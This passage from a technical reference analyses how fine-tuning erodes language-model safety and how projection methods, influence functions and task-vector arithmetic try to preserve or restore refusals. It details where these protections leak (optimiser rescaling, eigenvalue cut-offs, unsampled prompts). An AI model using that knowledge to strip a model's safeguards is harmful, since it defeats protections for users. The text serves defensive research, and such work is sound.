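The quartic law assumes training without projection. In the two-parameter example, an exact fixed projection cancelled curvature coupling, and the same holds in any number of dimensions. Let $S$ be the projection onto the protected directions and $P = I - S$ the projection that removes them. If plain gradient descent applies $P$ to every gradient $g_k$, the total movement after $N$ steps is

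$$\theta_N - \theta_0 = -\eta \sum_{k=1}^{N} P g_k .$$

Since $SP = 0$, it follows that $S(\theta_N - \theta_0) = 0$ for any $N$, however strongly curvature coupling turns the gradients $g_k$ towards the protected directions.

The second-order expansion behind the quartic law gives the same answer. A projected gradient flow follows $-Pg$, so its second-order term is $\tfrac{t^2}{2} P\,\nabla g\,P g$, and applying $S$ to this term gives zero. The projection in effect sets the coupling constant $\gamma$ to zero. The higher-order terms also vanish under $S$ for the same reason.

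Rotation is a more serious objection to a fixed projection. For NSPO and GuardSpace, it can't affect the recorded inputs if the constraint is exact, by the same layer-by-layer induction that applies to GPM. But it can affect other inputs, because changes to the early layers may move an unrecorded prompt's representation at later layers out of the protected subspace.

GuardSpace trains only the adapters, which satisfies the induction's condition on trained parameters. NSPO projects the gradients of weight matrices, so it would have to keep bias terms and normalisation parameters frozen to meet the same condition.

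Springer and colleagues did not test either method. The most relevant evidence comes from a GuardSpace experiment that measured the attack success rate after each pass through the data. The rate stayed near its minimum through eight passes with the projector, but rose above 20% after six or seven passes without it. At the batch size of 8 used for the baselines, eight passes are 1,000 updates, so the protection lasted at least that long in this case.

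### Projecting before or after the optimiser

The argument so far assumes that the model receives exactly the projected update, but Adam rescales the update's entries. For example, if Adam scales the entries of a projected gradient $(3,-3)$ by $\tfrac13$ and $1$, the update becomes $(1,-3)$, whose dot product with the protected direction $(1,1)$ is $-2$ instead of zero. Projecting again after the scaling gives $(2,-2)$, which is orthogonal to the protected direction.

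NSPO projects the gradient before the optimizer processes it. Its calculation assumes plain gradient descent, but its settings include a weight decay of 0.01, and its training framework normally runs AdamW. AdamW's momentum is harmless because it averages past gradients, and the average of vectors in a subspace stays in that subspace. Scaling a whole row of the gradient matrix by one factor is also harmless, because $P$ acts on each row separately. But AdamW also scales entries within a row by different amounts, which can move the row out of the subspace.

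A rough calculation indicates how large this distortion could be. On its first step, Adam divides each gradient entry by its own size, which leaves only the sign. If the entries behave like Gaussian noise, about 36% of the new step's squared length lies outside the original direction, spread over the whole space. If half of all directions are protected, about 18% of the squared length would lie in them. Adam's running averages become smoother later, so the distortion is probably smaller for most of the run, but it is not guaranteed to be negligible.

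Weight decay also acts after the projection, but it matters much less here. With a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, it shrinks the weights by at most one part in $10^8$ per step, so the multiplier rounds to 1 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

Rounding may be a bigger problem. Over 170 steps at this learning rate, Adam moves a typical weight by at most about 0.00017. Many models store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit format where neighbouring values near 0.02 are 0.00012 apart. If the finished model uses that format, rounding changes each entry of the update separately after the projection. But the errors are close to random, and random changes do relatively little damage.

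GuardSpace avoids the optimiser problem because its projector is part of the layer. Adam and weight decay change $A$ and $B$, but the product still passes through $P$ before it has any effect. Projecting the gradient of $A$ alone would not be enough. Suppose the changes to $A$ satisfy $\delta A\,X = 0$. Then

$$(B+\delta B)(A+\delta A)X = BAX + \delta B\,AX,$$

and the last term is generally nonzero because $A$ does not start at zero on harmful inputs. Placing $P$ after the whole product removes this term.

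Projection can also be applied after training. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes Safe LoRA, which compares each finished LoRA update with its projection onto a safety subspace and replaces the update if the two are too dissimilar. The subspace comes from the weights of an aligned model and its unaligned base, so the method needs no data. No optimiser can interfere with the projection at that point, yet 36.0% of replies were still unsafe in the GuardSpace comparison with 10% harmful data. Projecting after training helps little if the subspace poorly represents the protected behaviour. Ponkshe and colleagues found that helpful and harmful updates share many of their main directions, and concluded that linear methods cannot cleanly isolate safety in the weights.

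### Cut-offs and unsampled prompts

NSPO's eigenvalue cut-off causes some leakage, but there is a simple limit on it. Let $\Delta$ be the total change in a weight matrix, and suppose it stays in the subspace that $P$ allows. Every direction there has an eigenvalue of at most 0.0005, so

$$\|\Delta K\|_F^2 = \mathrm{Tr}(\Delta KK^\top\Delta^\top) \le 0.0005\,\|\Delta\|_F^2 ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The layer's outputs on all the recorded inputs together therefore move by at most 0.022 times the size of the weight change. The number of steps matters only through the total change. This assumes that the code uses $KK^\top$ as written, without dividing by the number of tokens, and it ignores the small errors that each layer passes on to the next.

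Niu and colleagues found that, as expected, a higher cut-off gave more room for safety training but damaged abilities more. Increasing the number of general examples from 500 to 2,000 had the opposite effect. Adding examples improves coverage, but it also enlarges the eigenvalues of $KK^\top$, so a fixed cut-off leaves fewer directions free. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes.

GuardSpace's formula keeps only directions with an eigenvalue of exactly zero, but with 520 prompts there may be none. Many of Llama-2-7B's layers receive vectors of length 4,096, and 520 prompts supply more than 4,096 vectors if they average at least eight tokens each. A diagram in the conference version labels the relevant eigenvalues "≈ 0", so the method presumably also uses a cut-off.

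Using too few prompts did far more harm. When the projector was built from 120 prompts, 24.8% of replies to new harmful requests were unsafe. With more than 220, the rate fell to between 4% and 6% and then levelled off. If the prompts are short, 120 of them leave many exactly null directions, so the failure can be explained without the cut-off or curvature coupling. It most likely happened because the sample missed directions that matter for other prompts. The levelling off is encouraging, although the test requests may resemble the sampled prompts more than a determined attacker's requests would.

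GuardSpace also records activations on prompts, not on the answers that follow them. Even an exact projection therefore preserves only the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply, because every later token depends on activations from the answer. Protecting the first token may still help considerably, since Guo and colleagues restored many refusals just by starting each answer with an apology.

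### Newer methods that measure safety differently

Several methods from 2026 move away from a fixed projector based on layer inputs. In safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), Zhang, Hu and colleagues remove the parts of each gradient that conflict with a low-rank subspace of safety gradients. They estimate the main safety direction from a single example. Like OGD's stored gradients, this subspace can become outdated even for that example, so their theorem bounds the drift in safety rather than claiming it is zero. They also report that SPF holds up under deep fine-tuning, which is evidence that the protection is not merely temporary but does not explain why it lasts.

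*SPARD* (2026) reverses the order by first taking a step on the user's task, then moving the resulting parameters back into a region where a linear approximation predicts an acceptable loss on a set of safety examples. The approximation is still only first-order, but the correction depends on the current safety loss. Unlike a fixed projector, *SPARD* can therefore make a larger correction when earlier steps have caused damage.

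*DNAlign* (Dang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) leaves the weights unchanged and steers the model while it writes. It adds a control signal to the model's internal state, after removing from that signal the main directions of the states that neutral prompts produce. There are no weight updates, so nothing accumulates over training. However, the exact guarantee does not carry over. A weight change $\Delta$ multiplies the input $x$, so it has no effect when $\Delta x = 0$. A signal $u$ added to a state $o$ changes the output scores from $Wo$ to $Wo + Wu$, and $Wu$ need not be zero when $u$ is orthogonal to $o$.

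### Experiments that would separate the causes

A few inexpensive measurements could show which problem matters most in practice.

- **Cut-off or optimiser:** During an NSPO run, compute $\Delta K$ for each layer on the recorded inputs. Movement within the limit of 0.022 times the weight change could come from the cut-off. Anything beyond it would point to the optimiser or rounding.
- **Order of projection:** Run NSPO twice, projecting before Adam in one run and after it in the other. Hu and colleagues tested a different repair to Adam in continual learning, with mixed results, but the NSPO paper has no such comparison.
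- **Coverage:** Compare the change in outputs on the recorded prompts with the change on new prompts of the same kind. GuardSpace's experiment with different numbers of prompts comes closest, but it measured only new ones.
- **Rotation:** Recompute the projector halfway through training, keeping the number of protected directions constant. Bennani and colleagues refreshed stored gradients in small image networks, but they added directions instead of replacing them.

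Niu and colleagues examined how their models' internal states moved on general prompts. For Qwen, the shift under NSPO was about as large as under GRPO with its KL penalty, and smaller than without the penalty. An exact constraint would have prevented any shift on the recorded prompts. However, the plots do not separate recorded prompts from new ones, and they use t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions without preserving distances. They therefore don't show whether the constraint allowed changes on recorded prompts or the shift came from prompts it did not cover.

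## Influence functions and predictions that fade with training

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example were given slightly more or less weight. The idea comes from robust statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to machine learning in 2017. Unlike methods such as GPM and NSPO, which alter each update to protect a behaviour, influence functions predict the effect of the data without changing training.

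Alignment researchers use such forecasts to trace a behaviour back to the training examples behind it, which is the aim of *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They also use them to conclude that adding or removing some data will not change a behaviour, which is a first-order guarantee. The gradient-conflict explanation of lost refusals uses closely related scores, and certified data removal starts from the same formula.

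### The classical formula

Let $J(\theta)$ be the average loss over $N$ training examples and $l(\theta)$ the loss on one of them. Give that example a small extra weight $\varepsilon$, so that training minimises $J + \varepsilon l$. At the new minimum $\theta(\varepsilon)$ the gradient is zero:

$$\nabla J(\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\,\nabla l(\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0 .$$

Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives $H\,\tfrac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla l = 0$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $J$, and therefore

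$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla l .$$

Removing the example means setting $\varepsilon = -1/N$, which moves the parameters by about $H^{-1}\nabla l/N$. The dot product of this move with the gradient of a test loss estimates the change in that loss.

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training reaches it, and that every eigenvalue of $H$ is positive. Logistic regression with weight decay meets these conditions. *Steering by Influence* (2026), which steers a model's internal state using data weighted by influence scores, notes that modern networks generally do not meet them. Practitioners therefore replace $H$ with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation with no negative eigenvalues, and add a small damping constant $\lambda$ to each eigenvalue to make the matrix invertible.

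The formula also does not depend on when an example appeared in training. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, note that two identical examples always get the same score, wherever they appear in the training order. Large language models are often trained on each example only once, so the order may matter a good deal.

### TracIn

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues published in 2020, follows the training path and needs no inverse Hessian. Each step that includes the example with extra weight $\varepsilon$ moves the parameters by an extra $-\eta_t\varepsilon\nabla l(\theta_t)$. Adding these up gives

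$$\frac{d\theta_T}{d\varepsilon} \approx -\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\eta_t\,\nabla l(\theta_t).$$

This does not require training to reach a minimum. But the sum leaves out how a change at one step affects later steps. To save computation, users often evaluate it at only a few checkpoints, or only at the last one. With a single checkpoint, the score is a dot product between two gradients, so an example scores zero if its gradient is orthogonal to that of the protected behaviour.

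### The recursion in one parameter

One parameter is enough to show where both formulas go wrong. Suppose the training loss has constant curvature $h$ and the example has constant gradient $g$. Let $r(t)$ be the derivative of the parameter with respect to $\varepsilon$ after $t$ steps. Differentiating an ordinary gradient step gives

$$r(t+1) = (1-\eta h)\,r(t) - \eta g .$$

The term $-\eta g$ is the example's new push. The term $-\eta h\,r(t)$ arises because earlier pushes have moved the parameter to a place where the rest of the data has a different gradient. TracIn leaves it out. Starting from $r(0)=0$, the solution is

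$$r(T) = -\frac{g}{h}\Big(1-(1-\eta h)^T\Big).$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, $g = 1$ and 100 steps, the three calculations come out as follows.

| Curvature $h$ | Exact recursion | Classical formula | TracIn sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1 | −10 |
| 0 | −10 | undefined | −10 |
| −0.5 | −261 | +2 | −10 |

When the curvature is positive, the rest of the data keeps pulling the parameter back, and the influence settles at the value given by the classical formula. TracIn overstates this value tenfold. When the curvature is negative, the effect of each push grows by 5% per step. TracIn then understates the influence by a factor of 26, and the classical formula has the wrong sign because it describes how a maximum shifts, while training moves the parameter away from that maximum.

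With many parameters the recursion becomes $r(t+1) = (I-\eta H_t)\,r(t) - \eta g_t$, and the Hessian can change the influence's direction as well as its size. Suppose a model has two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and its training loss has zero curvature along each axis and a mixed second derivative of 0.1. If the example pushes only along $x$ and the protected behaviour depends only on $y$, every dot product in the TracIn sum is zero. But after 100 steps with $\eta = 0.1$, the exact influence is −11.7 on $x$ and 5.4 on $y$. An example can therefore be orthogonal to a protected behaviour at every checkpoint and still affect it by the end of training, because curvature coupling also acts on changes in the data.

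### The divergence of two training runs

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, derived the general form of this recursion for stochastic gradient descent. The derivative of the final parameters is the TracIn sum plus a second sum, $-\sum_t \eta_t H_t r(t)$, which the original analysis of TracIn missed.

They also showed that the classical formula depends less on convexity than most people had assumed. If the Hessian at a stationary point is invertible, the reweighted loss has a stationary point nearby, and $-H^{-1}\nabla l$ describes how that point moves. But retraining is not guaranteed to reach it. The Hessian is also hard to invert in practice. In their ResNet, its lowest eigenvalue was about −5, while the regularisation was of the order of 0.0001, far too weak to make that eigenvalue positive.

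Their main theorem bounds how far apart two runs can drift. Both runs start at the same parameters and use the same batches, but one gives some data an extra weight $\varepsilon$. Suppose that the extra weight changes the gradient by at most $C\varepsilon$, and that the gradient changes by at most $A$ per unit of distance. In each step, the gap between the runs can grow by a factor of $1+\eta A$ and by a further $\eta C\varepsilon$. Multiplying these factors together yields

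$$\|\theta_{\varepsilon,T}-\theta_{0,T}\| \le C\varepsilon\, S\,\big(1+e^{2AS}\big),$$

where $S$ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The constant $A$ ignores the sign of the curvature, so the bound grows exponentially even for $h=1$, where the true influence settles at −1. It permits exponential divergence without showing that it occurs.

To see whether it does, Schioppa and colleagues continued training two partly trained networks: BERT, a language model, on sentiment classification, and a ResNet on CIFAR-10. They gave 16 training examples extra weight and kept the batch order and all other randomness fixed. The gap between the original and reweighted runs grew exponentially with $S$, quickly at first and then more slowly. In BERT's slower phase, the logarithm of the gap rose by 30 to 130 per unit of $S$. At the learning rate of 0.00001 that they list for BERT, the gap would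 double every 500 to 2,300 steps.

#### Fading scores

A second experiment tested the predictions themselves.

1. Take a checkpoint and compute influence scores between 32 training examples and 16 test examples.
2. For each training example, continue training from the checkpoint with that example's weight lowered by 0.01, again with a fixed batch order.
3. After each step, record how much the loss on each test example differs from its value in the unaltered run.
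4. Correlate these 512 differences with the original scores.
5. Repeat everything nine times with different examples.

For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, TracIn's correlation peaked at only about 0.3 and took longer to fade. Neither starting from a later BERT checkpoint nor using three checkpoints in TracIn made a real difference. BERT's correlation faded more slowly with plain stochastic gradient descent than with Adam, but the researchers did not establish why.

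Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence scores can predict the effect of only a limited number of fine-tuning steps, and that retraining from scratch is the wrong way to judge them. Within that limit, they found the scores useful for correcting errors. When a model misclassified a test example, they relabelled the 50 training examples most responsible and fine-tuned the model on them for at most 50 steps. For BERT, this corrected far more errors than relabelling random examples did, but for the ResNet the success rate was only 2% better.

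The fading has two possible causes, which call for different remedies. One is that the scores came from a single checkpoint, so they omitted the Hessian's later effects. The other is that a weight change of 0.01 may have become too large for a linear approximation, so that even the exact derivative was no longer useful. Schioppa and colleagues stress the second cause. But their bound is proportional to $\varepsilon$ for a run of any fixed length, so it does not rule out an accurate linear prediction for a small enough change. Distinguishing the two causes requires the exact derivative, which they did not compute.

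### What the classical scores do predict

Much simpler tests had already shown poor agreement with retraining. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) trained networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements. They removed influential examples one at a time and continued training from the finished parameters for 7,500 steps. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Weight decay adds a positive constant to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, which in the recursion shrinks disturbances that would otherwise persist or grow.

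The correlation was lower in larger networks, falling from 0.82 to 0.56 as the width rose from 8 to 50 units. It also dropped considerably when the depth reached eight layers. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose with depth, and Basu and colleagues think this partly explains the lower correlation.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the disagreement into five parts:

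- **Warm-start gap:** retraining from a random start ends somewhere different from retraining that begins at the finished parameters.
- **Proximity gap:** damping acts as a penalty on moving away from those parameters.
- **Non-convergence gap:** training usually stops before the minimum, so retraining also fits the remaining data better.
- **Linearisation error:** the response to the data change is not a straight line.
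- **Solver error:** software only approximates the inverse Hessian.

The three gaps were larger than the two errors on every task, from regression to a small language model, and at least ten times larger for most networks. Influence functions were therefore fairly accurate estimates of a different quantity from the one people had meant to estimate.

Bae, Ng and colleagues call the answer to that question the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If training ended at $\theta_s$, the PBRF is the $\theta$ that minimises

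$$\frac1N\sum_i D_i(\theta,\theta_s) - \varepsilon\, l(\theta) + \frac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta_s\|^2 ,$$

with $\varepsilon = 1/N$ for removing one example. Here $D_i$ measures how much the prediction on training example $i$ has changed, and it is zero if the prediction is the same. The PBRF raises the loss on the removed example while disturbing the other predictions and the parameters as little as possible.

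The table shows how well influence scores ranked the effects of removing single examples from handwritten-digit data, under three definitions of the true effect.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from finished parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
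| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

They removed only 20 examples per network, so correlations of up to about 0.45 in either direction could easily be chance. All the correlations for the PBRF are larger than that, but none of those for retraining from scratch are.

The two groups disagree about how network size affects the error. Bae, Ng and colleagues found no strong link between depth and any part of the error, and their linearisation error fell with width. The width results may be compatible, because Basu and colleagues measured the total disagreement with retraining, of which linearisation error is only one part. A wider network is closer to linear but also has more solutions that fit the data equally well, so retraining has more possible outcomes.

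*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, reports that the original influence function performs poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as a remedy. The PBRF works well for finding mislabelled examples but is much less suitable for showing that a protected behaviour will survive a change of data. Its definition penalises changes in the model's predictions, which real retraining does not do. If the protected behaviour resembles the training data, the PBRF therefore partly assumes what the guarantee is supposed to establish.

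### Differentiating through the run

The direct remedy is to apply the recursion to the training run that actually took place. If the model used an example only at step $k$, with gradient $g_k$, then the derivative of the final parameters with respect to that example's weight is

$$-\eta_k\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{k+1}H_{k+1})\,g_k .$$

Researchers call this unrolling. It doesn't require training to have reached a minimum of the loss, and it accounts for the order of the data, but a straightforward implementation has to store the parameters at every step. When Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) published *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, the largest exactly unrolled network they knew of had 300,000 parameters.

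#### SOURCE

Their own method, SOURCE, divides the run into a few segments and treats the average Hessian and gradient as constant within each. Along a direction with curvature $\sigma$, a segment of $K$ steps multiplies the example's gradient by

$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma},$$

which is the solution of the one-parameter recursion with an exponential in place of the power. The expression is close to $1/\sigma$ in steep directions, as in the classical formula, and close to $\eta K$ in flat ones, as in TracIn. Each earlier formula is therefore right in a different part of the space. The expression also behaves much like $1/(\sigma+\lambda)$ with $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$, so the damping constant that practitioners usually tune by hand corresponds to the inverse of the training time.

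SOURCE requires the compute of an ordinary influence function multiplied by the number of checkpoints, which was six in most of the experiments. The usual measure of accuracy is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To compute it, researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the data and calculate the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs. SOURCE scored higher than four other methods on nearly every task. Its advantage was clearest in networks trained for only three epochs or on two datasets in turn, where the classical assumptions fail most obviously.

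However, SOURCE uses the Gauss–Newton matrix, so $\sigma$ is never negative. This makes the calculation stable but excludes the exponential growth that Schioppa and colleagues observed. In the example with $h=-0.5$, the largest influence SOURCE could give is −10, the same as TracIn and far from −261.

#### Data-value embedding

Wang and colleagues apply the unrolled formula to single examples in language-model training. For each example they compute a vector, the data-value embedding, that combines the example's gradient with the effect of all later steps. The influence on any test loss is then one dot product. They replace each Hessian with a sum of products of gradients, which lets them work backwards from the last step.

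The resulting formula shows how training examples interact. For example, an early text on quantum computing loses influence if the model later trains on many similar texts, since it would have learned much the same thing from those. When Pythia-410M trained on 1% of a large text collection, the most influential examples came in a very brief period at the start and again towards the end, with a long period of low influence between.

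Wang and colleagues prove that the error of the unrolled estimate need not grow with the number of steps $T$. One condition is that the maximum learning rate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, so a run four times as long needs a maximum rate half as high. The proof applies to the formula with true Hessians, but Wang and colleagues substitute a form of the empirical Fisher matrix for them. Like the matrix in SOURCE, this substitute has no negative eigenvalues, so if the learning rate is small enough for stable training, each factor in the product either shrinks an influence or leaves its length unchanged.

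#### The curse of unrolling

Unrolling can also be inaccurate for predicting what would happen at convergence. Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, study algorithms in which each step multiplies the distance between any two starting points by at most $\rho < 1$. The parameters then approach their limit steadily, but the error in the derivative can rise before it falls. Their bound on this error contains a term proportional to $k\rho^{k-1}$ after $k$ steps. For $\rho = 0.99$, that term grows to 37 times its initial size at about step 100, then declines.

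They recommend leaving the early steps out of the differentiation, which is reasonable when the starting point doesn't affect the final answer. In data attribution, though, those steps contain some of the data whose effect one wants to know, and Wang and colleagues found that early data can be among the most influential. Neural networks also do not generally satisfy the contraction condition. The curse concerns the distance from a converged answer, so it does not make the derivative of a finite run any less exact.

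### Exact influence with MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computed that exact derivative for much larger models. Its algorithm, REPLAY, goes backwards through training and applies the chain rule to each step, including the optimiser's internal state. *GUILD* (2026), which applies MAGIC to robot training, explains that REPLAY keeps only occasional checkpoints and reruns the steps between them whenever it needs an intermediate model. The memory required for a run of $T$ steps grows only as $\log T$.

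MAGIC needs three to five times as much compute as training the model to calculate the influence of all the training data on one test example. The compute grows in proportion to the number of test examples, so MAGIC is better suited to studying one important behaviour than to surveying thousands.

Ilyas and Engstrom also fix every source of randomness, such as the initial parameters and the data order, so they can predict how one particular model would have turned out. Most earlier work predicted an average over possible runs. The goal of distributional attribution, a framework from 2025, is to predict the whole distribution of outcomes across random seeds. That distribution is more relevant to a developer who plans to retrain with a new seed, and averaging MAGIC's predictions over several seeds would give at least its mean.

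For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the LDS was 0.96 with random sets of 1% of the training data removed, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions using LoRA, the LDS was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The predictions were also close to the true losses in absolute terms.

A linear prediction remained accurate after a complete training run once the derivative included the whole run, so the scores of Schioppa and colleagues probably failed mainly because they came from a single checkpoint, and less because the data change was too large. The comparison is imperfect because the models and tasks differ and because MAGIC requires smooth training, in which a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred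 preliminary training steps are enough to fix this, but MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the data in those steps.

#### Results on language models

The newest measurements come from *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026), which introduces SPELL, a method meant to reduce the computation needed for many test examples. One backward pass through training can measure the influence on any weighted combination of test losses. SPELL chooses a small number of combinations and uses them to estimate the influence on each test loss. The table shows the LDS for 500 test examples, for which exact MAGIC needs 500 passes.

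| Model | Data removed | MAGIC, 500 passes | SPELL, 100 passes | SPELL, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, trained from scratch | 1% | 0.909 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| | 5% | 0.778 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Language model (92 million parameters), fine-tuned | 1% | 0.995 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| | 5% | 0.996 | 0.55 | 0.39 |

MAGIC's predictions were almost perfect for the language model and clearly worse for the ResNet. Fine-tuning from a fixed checkpoint may stay closer to the linear regime than training from scratch. The language model also had only 2,048 training examples, so removing 5% of them meant removing about 100 examples, compared with 2,500 for the ResNet. SPELL beat the other low-compute methods at these compute budgets, but with a tenth of the passes it scored less than 40% as high as MAGIC.

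Work on larger language models mostly relies on approximations that need less computation. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library, includes tests on models of up to seven billion parameters. The tests compare attribution scores with the results of retraining the model after removing a training sequence from the step where it originally appeared. To detect the tiny changes in loss, the researchers had to switch off dropout and use full 32-bit arithmetic. The influence of a single sequence can therefore be smaller than the rounding noise of an ordinary training run.

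*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) observes that researchers have largely developed attribution methods separately from ways to evaluate them, because true counterfactuals require retraining. Its benchmark keeps the training procedure fixed and changes one property of the text collection at a time. The effect of such a change is closer to what a developer wants to know than the effect of deleting a random sequence.

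### The size of the data change

Unrolling removes the approximation along the training run but still treats the effect of changing the data weights as linear. MAGIC takes the derivative with all the data at full weight and extrapolates linearly from there. Ilyas and Engstrom found that its accuracy fell as they removed more data, up to 20%, which they attribute to curvature in the space of data weights. Bae, Ng and colleagues also saw linearisation error rise sharply as they removed more examples.

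The first two-parameter example in this reference, with training loss $-x+0.1xy$ and protected loss $50y^2$, shows how this happens. Under plain gradient descent, multiplying the training loss by a weight $w$ has the same effect as multiplying the training time by $w$, so the damage at $t=2$ is about $2w^4$. Its derivative at full weight ($w=1$) is 8. The table compares the predicted and actual reductions in damage from lowering the weight.

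| Reduction in weight | Predicted reduction in damage | Actual reduction in damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.080 | 0.079 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 8.0 | 2.0 |

The derivative is exact in every row. The prediction is nearly perfect for a 1% change, but for complete removal it is four times too large and implies a negative protected loss.

Random removals may also be an easy test. As with leaks, effects that point the same way add up to far more than effects in random directions. The examples that teach a particular habit have aligned effects, so a method that predicts the result of removing a random 1% of the data may not do so when a developer removes the 1% that teaches that habit. Bae, Lin and colleagues tested targeted removals with SOURCE. It found influential examples better than the methods it was compared with, but the test measured whether the model's predictions flipped, not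 whether the estimated effect sizes were right.

Judging a new dataset before any fine-tuning is harder still, because the relevant derivative is at $w=0$, where the new data has not yet moved the model. If the model will train only on the new data, the Hessian of the weighted loss is also zero there. Every factor $I-\eta H$ is then the identity, and the exact unrolled derivative reduces to the initial gradient multiplied by the training time. In the two-parameter example, the predicted damage is zero, while the actual damage at full weight is 2.0. Differentiating through the run therefore gives the same false assurance as checking that the first update is orthogonal to the protected behaviour. The derivative at any positive weight would reveal the problem, but computing it requires training on the new data, after which one could measure the protected behaviour directly.

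## Task arithmetic and the addition of fine-tuned changes

Task arithmetic combines separate training runs by adding and subtracting their weight changes. If a developer fine-tunes a model with weights $\theta_0$ on task $t$ and ends at $\theta_t$, the task vector is the difference

$$\tau_t = \theta_t - \theta_0 .$$

Ilharco and colleagues introduced the method in 2022. They observed that adding several task vectors to $\theta_0$ gives one model with several skills, and that subtracting a vector removes the corresponding skill. Merging requires no further training. Developers only need to multiply the vectors by a coefficient $\alpha$, which they usually choose by trying several values.

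Task arithmetic assumes that task vectors don't interfere with one another. Any first-order explanation for this has to hold for large weight changes, because each vector is the result of a complete fine-tuning run and a merge may add eight of them at once.

### Restoring refusals by addition

Alignment researchers have mainly used task arithmetic to repair chat models whose refusals weakened during fine-tuning. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, added a safety vector $\delta$ to the weakened model's weights. They computed $\delta$ by fine-tuning the aligned model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, on compliant answers to 100 harmful questions and subtracting the resulting weights from the aligned ones. The difference between the aligned model and its pretrained base would have been less suitable, because alignment training also makes a model more helpful.

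"Language Models are Homer Simpson! Safety Re-Alignment of Fine-tuned Language Models through ..." assumes that fine-tuning changes the weights by $\tau - \lambda\delta$, where $\tau$ is the useful change and $-\lambda\delta$ is the loss of safety. Adding $\gamma\delta$ reduces this loss to $-(\lambda-\gamma)\delta$. The paper uses $\gamma = 0.5$ for all five fine-tuning datasets, which cover code, mathematics and everyday instructions in three languages. On three safety benchmarks, the average share of unsafe answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% after LoRA fine-tuning and from 9.2% to 1.5% after full fine-tuning. The models kept most of their performance on the new tasks.

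On a new benchmark of 550 questions, the rates fell from 33.6% to 12.2% and from 22.2% to 4.3%. This test is less independent because the 100 questions used to build the safety vector came from the same benchmark.

These results are stronger evidence that the repair works than that the assumed decomposition is correct. *AsFT* found that refusals were most fragile in directions orthogonal to the difference between an aligned and an unaligned model, so fine-tuning probably also does damage that $-\lambda\delta$ does not describe. A strong enough push towards refusing could compensate for that damage without reversing it.

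Later methods refine this idea. *Safety Arithmetic* (2024) reports that a task-vector baseline cut Llama 2's attack success rate on the HEx-PHI benchmark from 42.4% to 24.9%. The full method, which also steers the model's activations, cut it to 11.8%. *LSSF* (2026) extracts low-rank components from the safety vector and adds only those to the fine-tuned model.

### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, define precisely what it means for task vectors not to interfere. They call the property weight disentanglement. It assumes that no input belongs to more than one task, and it has two parts:

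- On an input from task $t$, the merged model gives the same output as a model with only $\alpha_t\tau_t$ added.
- On an input from none of the tasks, the merged model gives the same output as the original model.

This definition doesn't require the model to be linear or the vectors to be small, so a model that met it exactly would have a guarantee over the whole range of coefficients. It also doesn't require the model to perform well on any of the tasks.

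To measure how far a model falls short for two tasks, they use the disentanglement error

$$\xi(\alpha_1,\alpha_2) = \sum_{t=1}^{2} \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu_t}\Big[\mathrm{dist}\big(f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_t\tau_t),\; f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_1\tau_1+\alpha_2\tau_2)\big)\Big],$$

where $\mu_t$ is the distribution of task $t$'s inputs. For image classifiers, the distance is 1 if the two models predict different classes and 0 if they agree. The error is therefore the share of task 1's images whose predicted class changes when $\tau_2$ is added, plus the corresponding share for task 2. It ranges from 0 to 2. In a small CLIP model, the error was low close to $\theta_0$ and rose when both coefficients exceeded 1.

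A low error is weak evidence that a merge is safe. The measure doesn't count changes too small to alter a prediction, and it uses only inputs from the two tasks, so it doesn't test the second part of the definition. A developer who adds a mathematics vector and a coding vector would have to test refusals separately.

### Overlap and the cross term

A Taylor expansion shows what disentanglement requires. Take an input $x$ from task 1 and add $\tau_2$ to a model that already contains $\tau_1$. To second order, the output changes by

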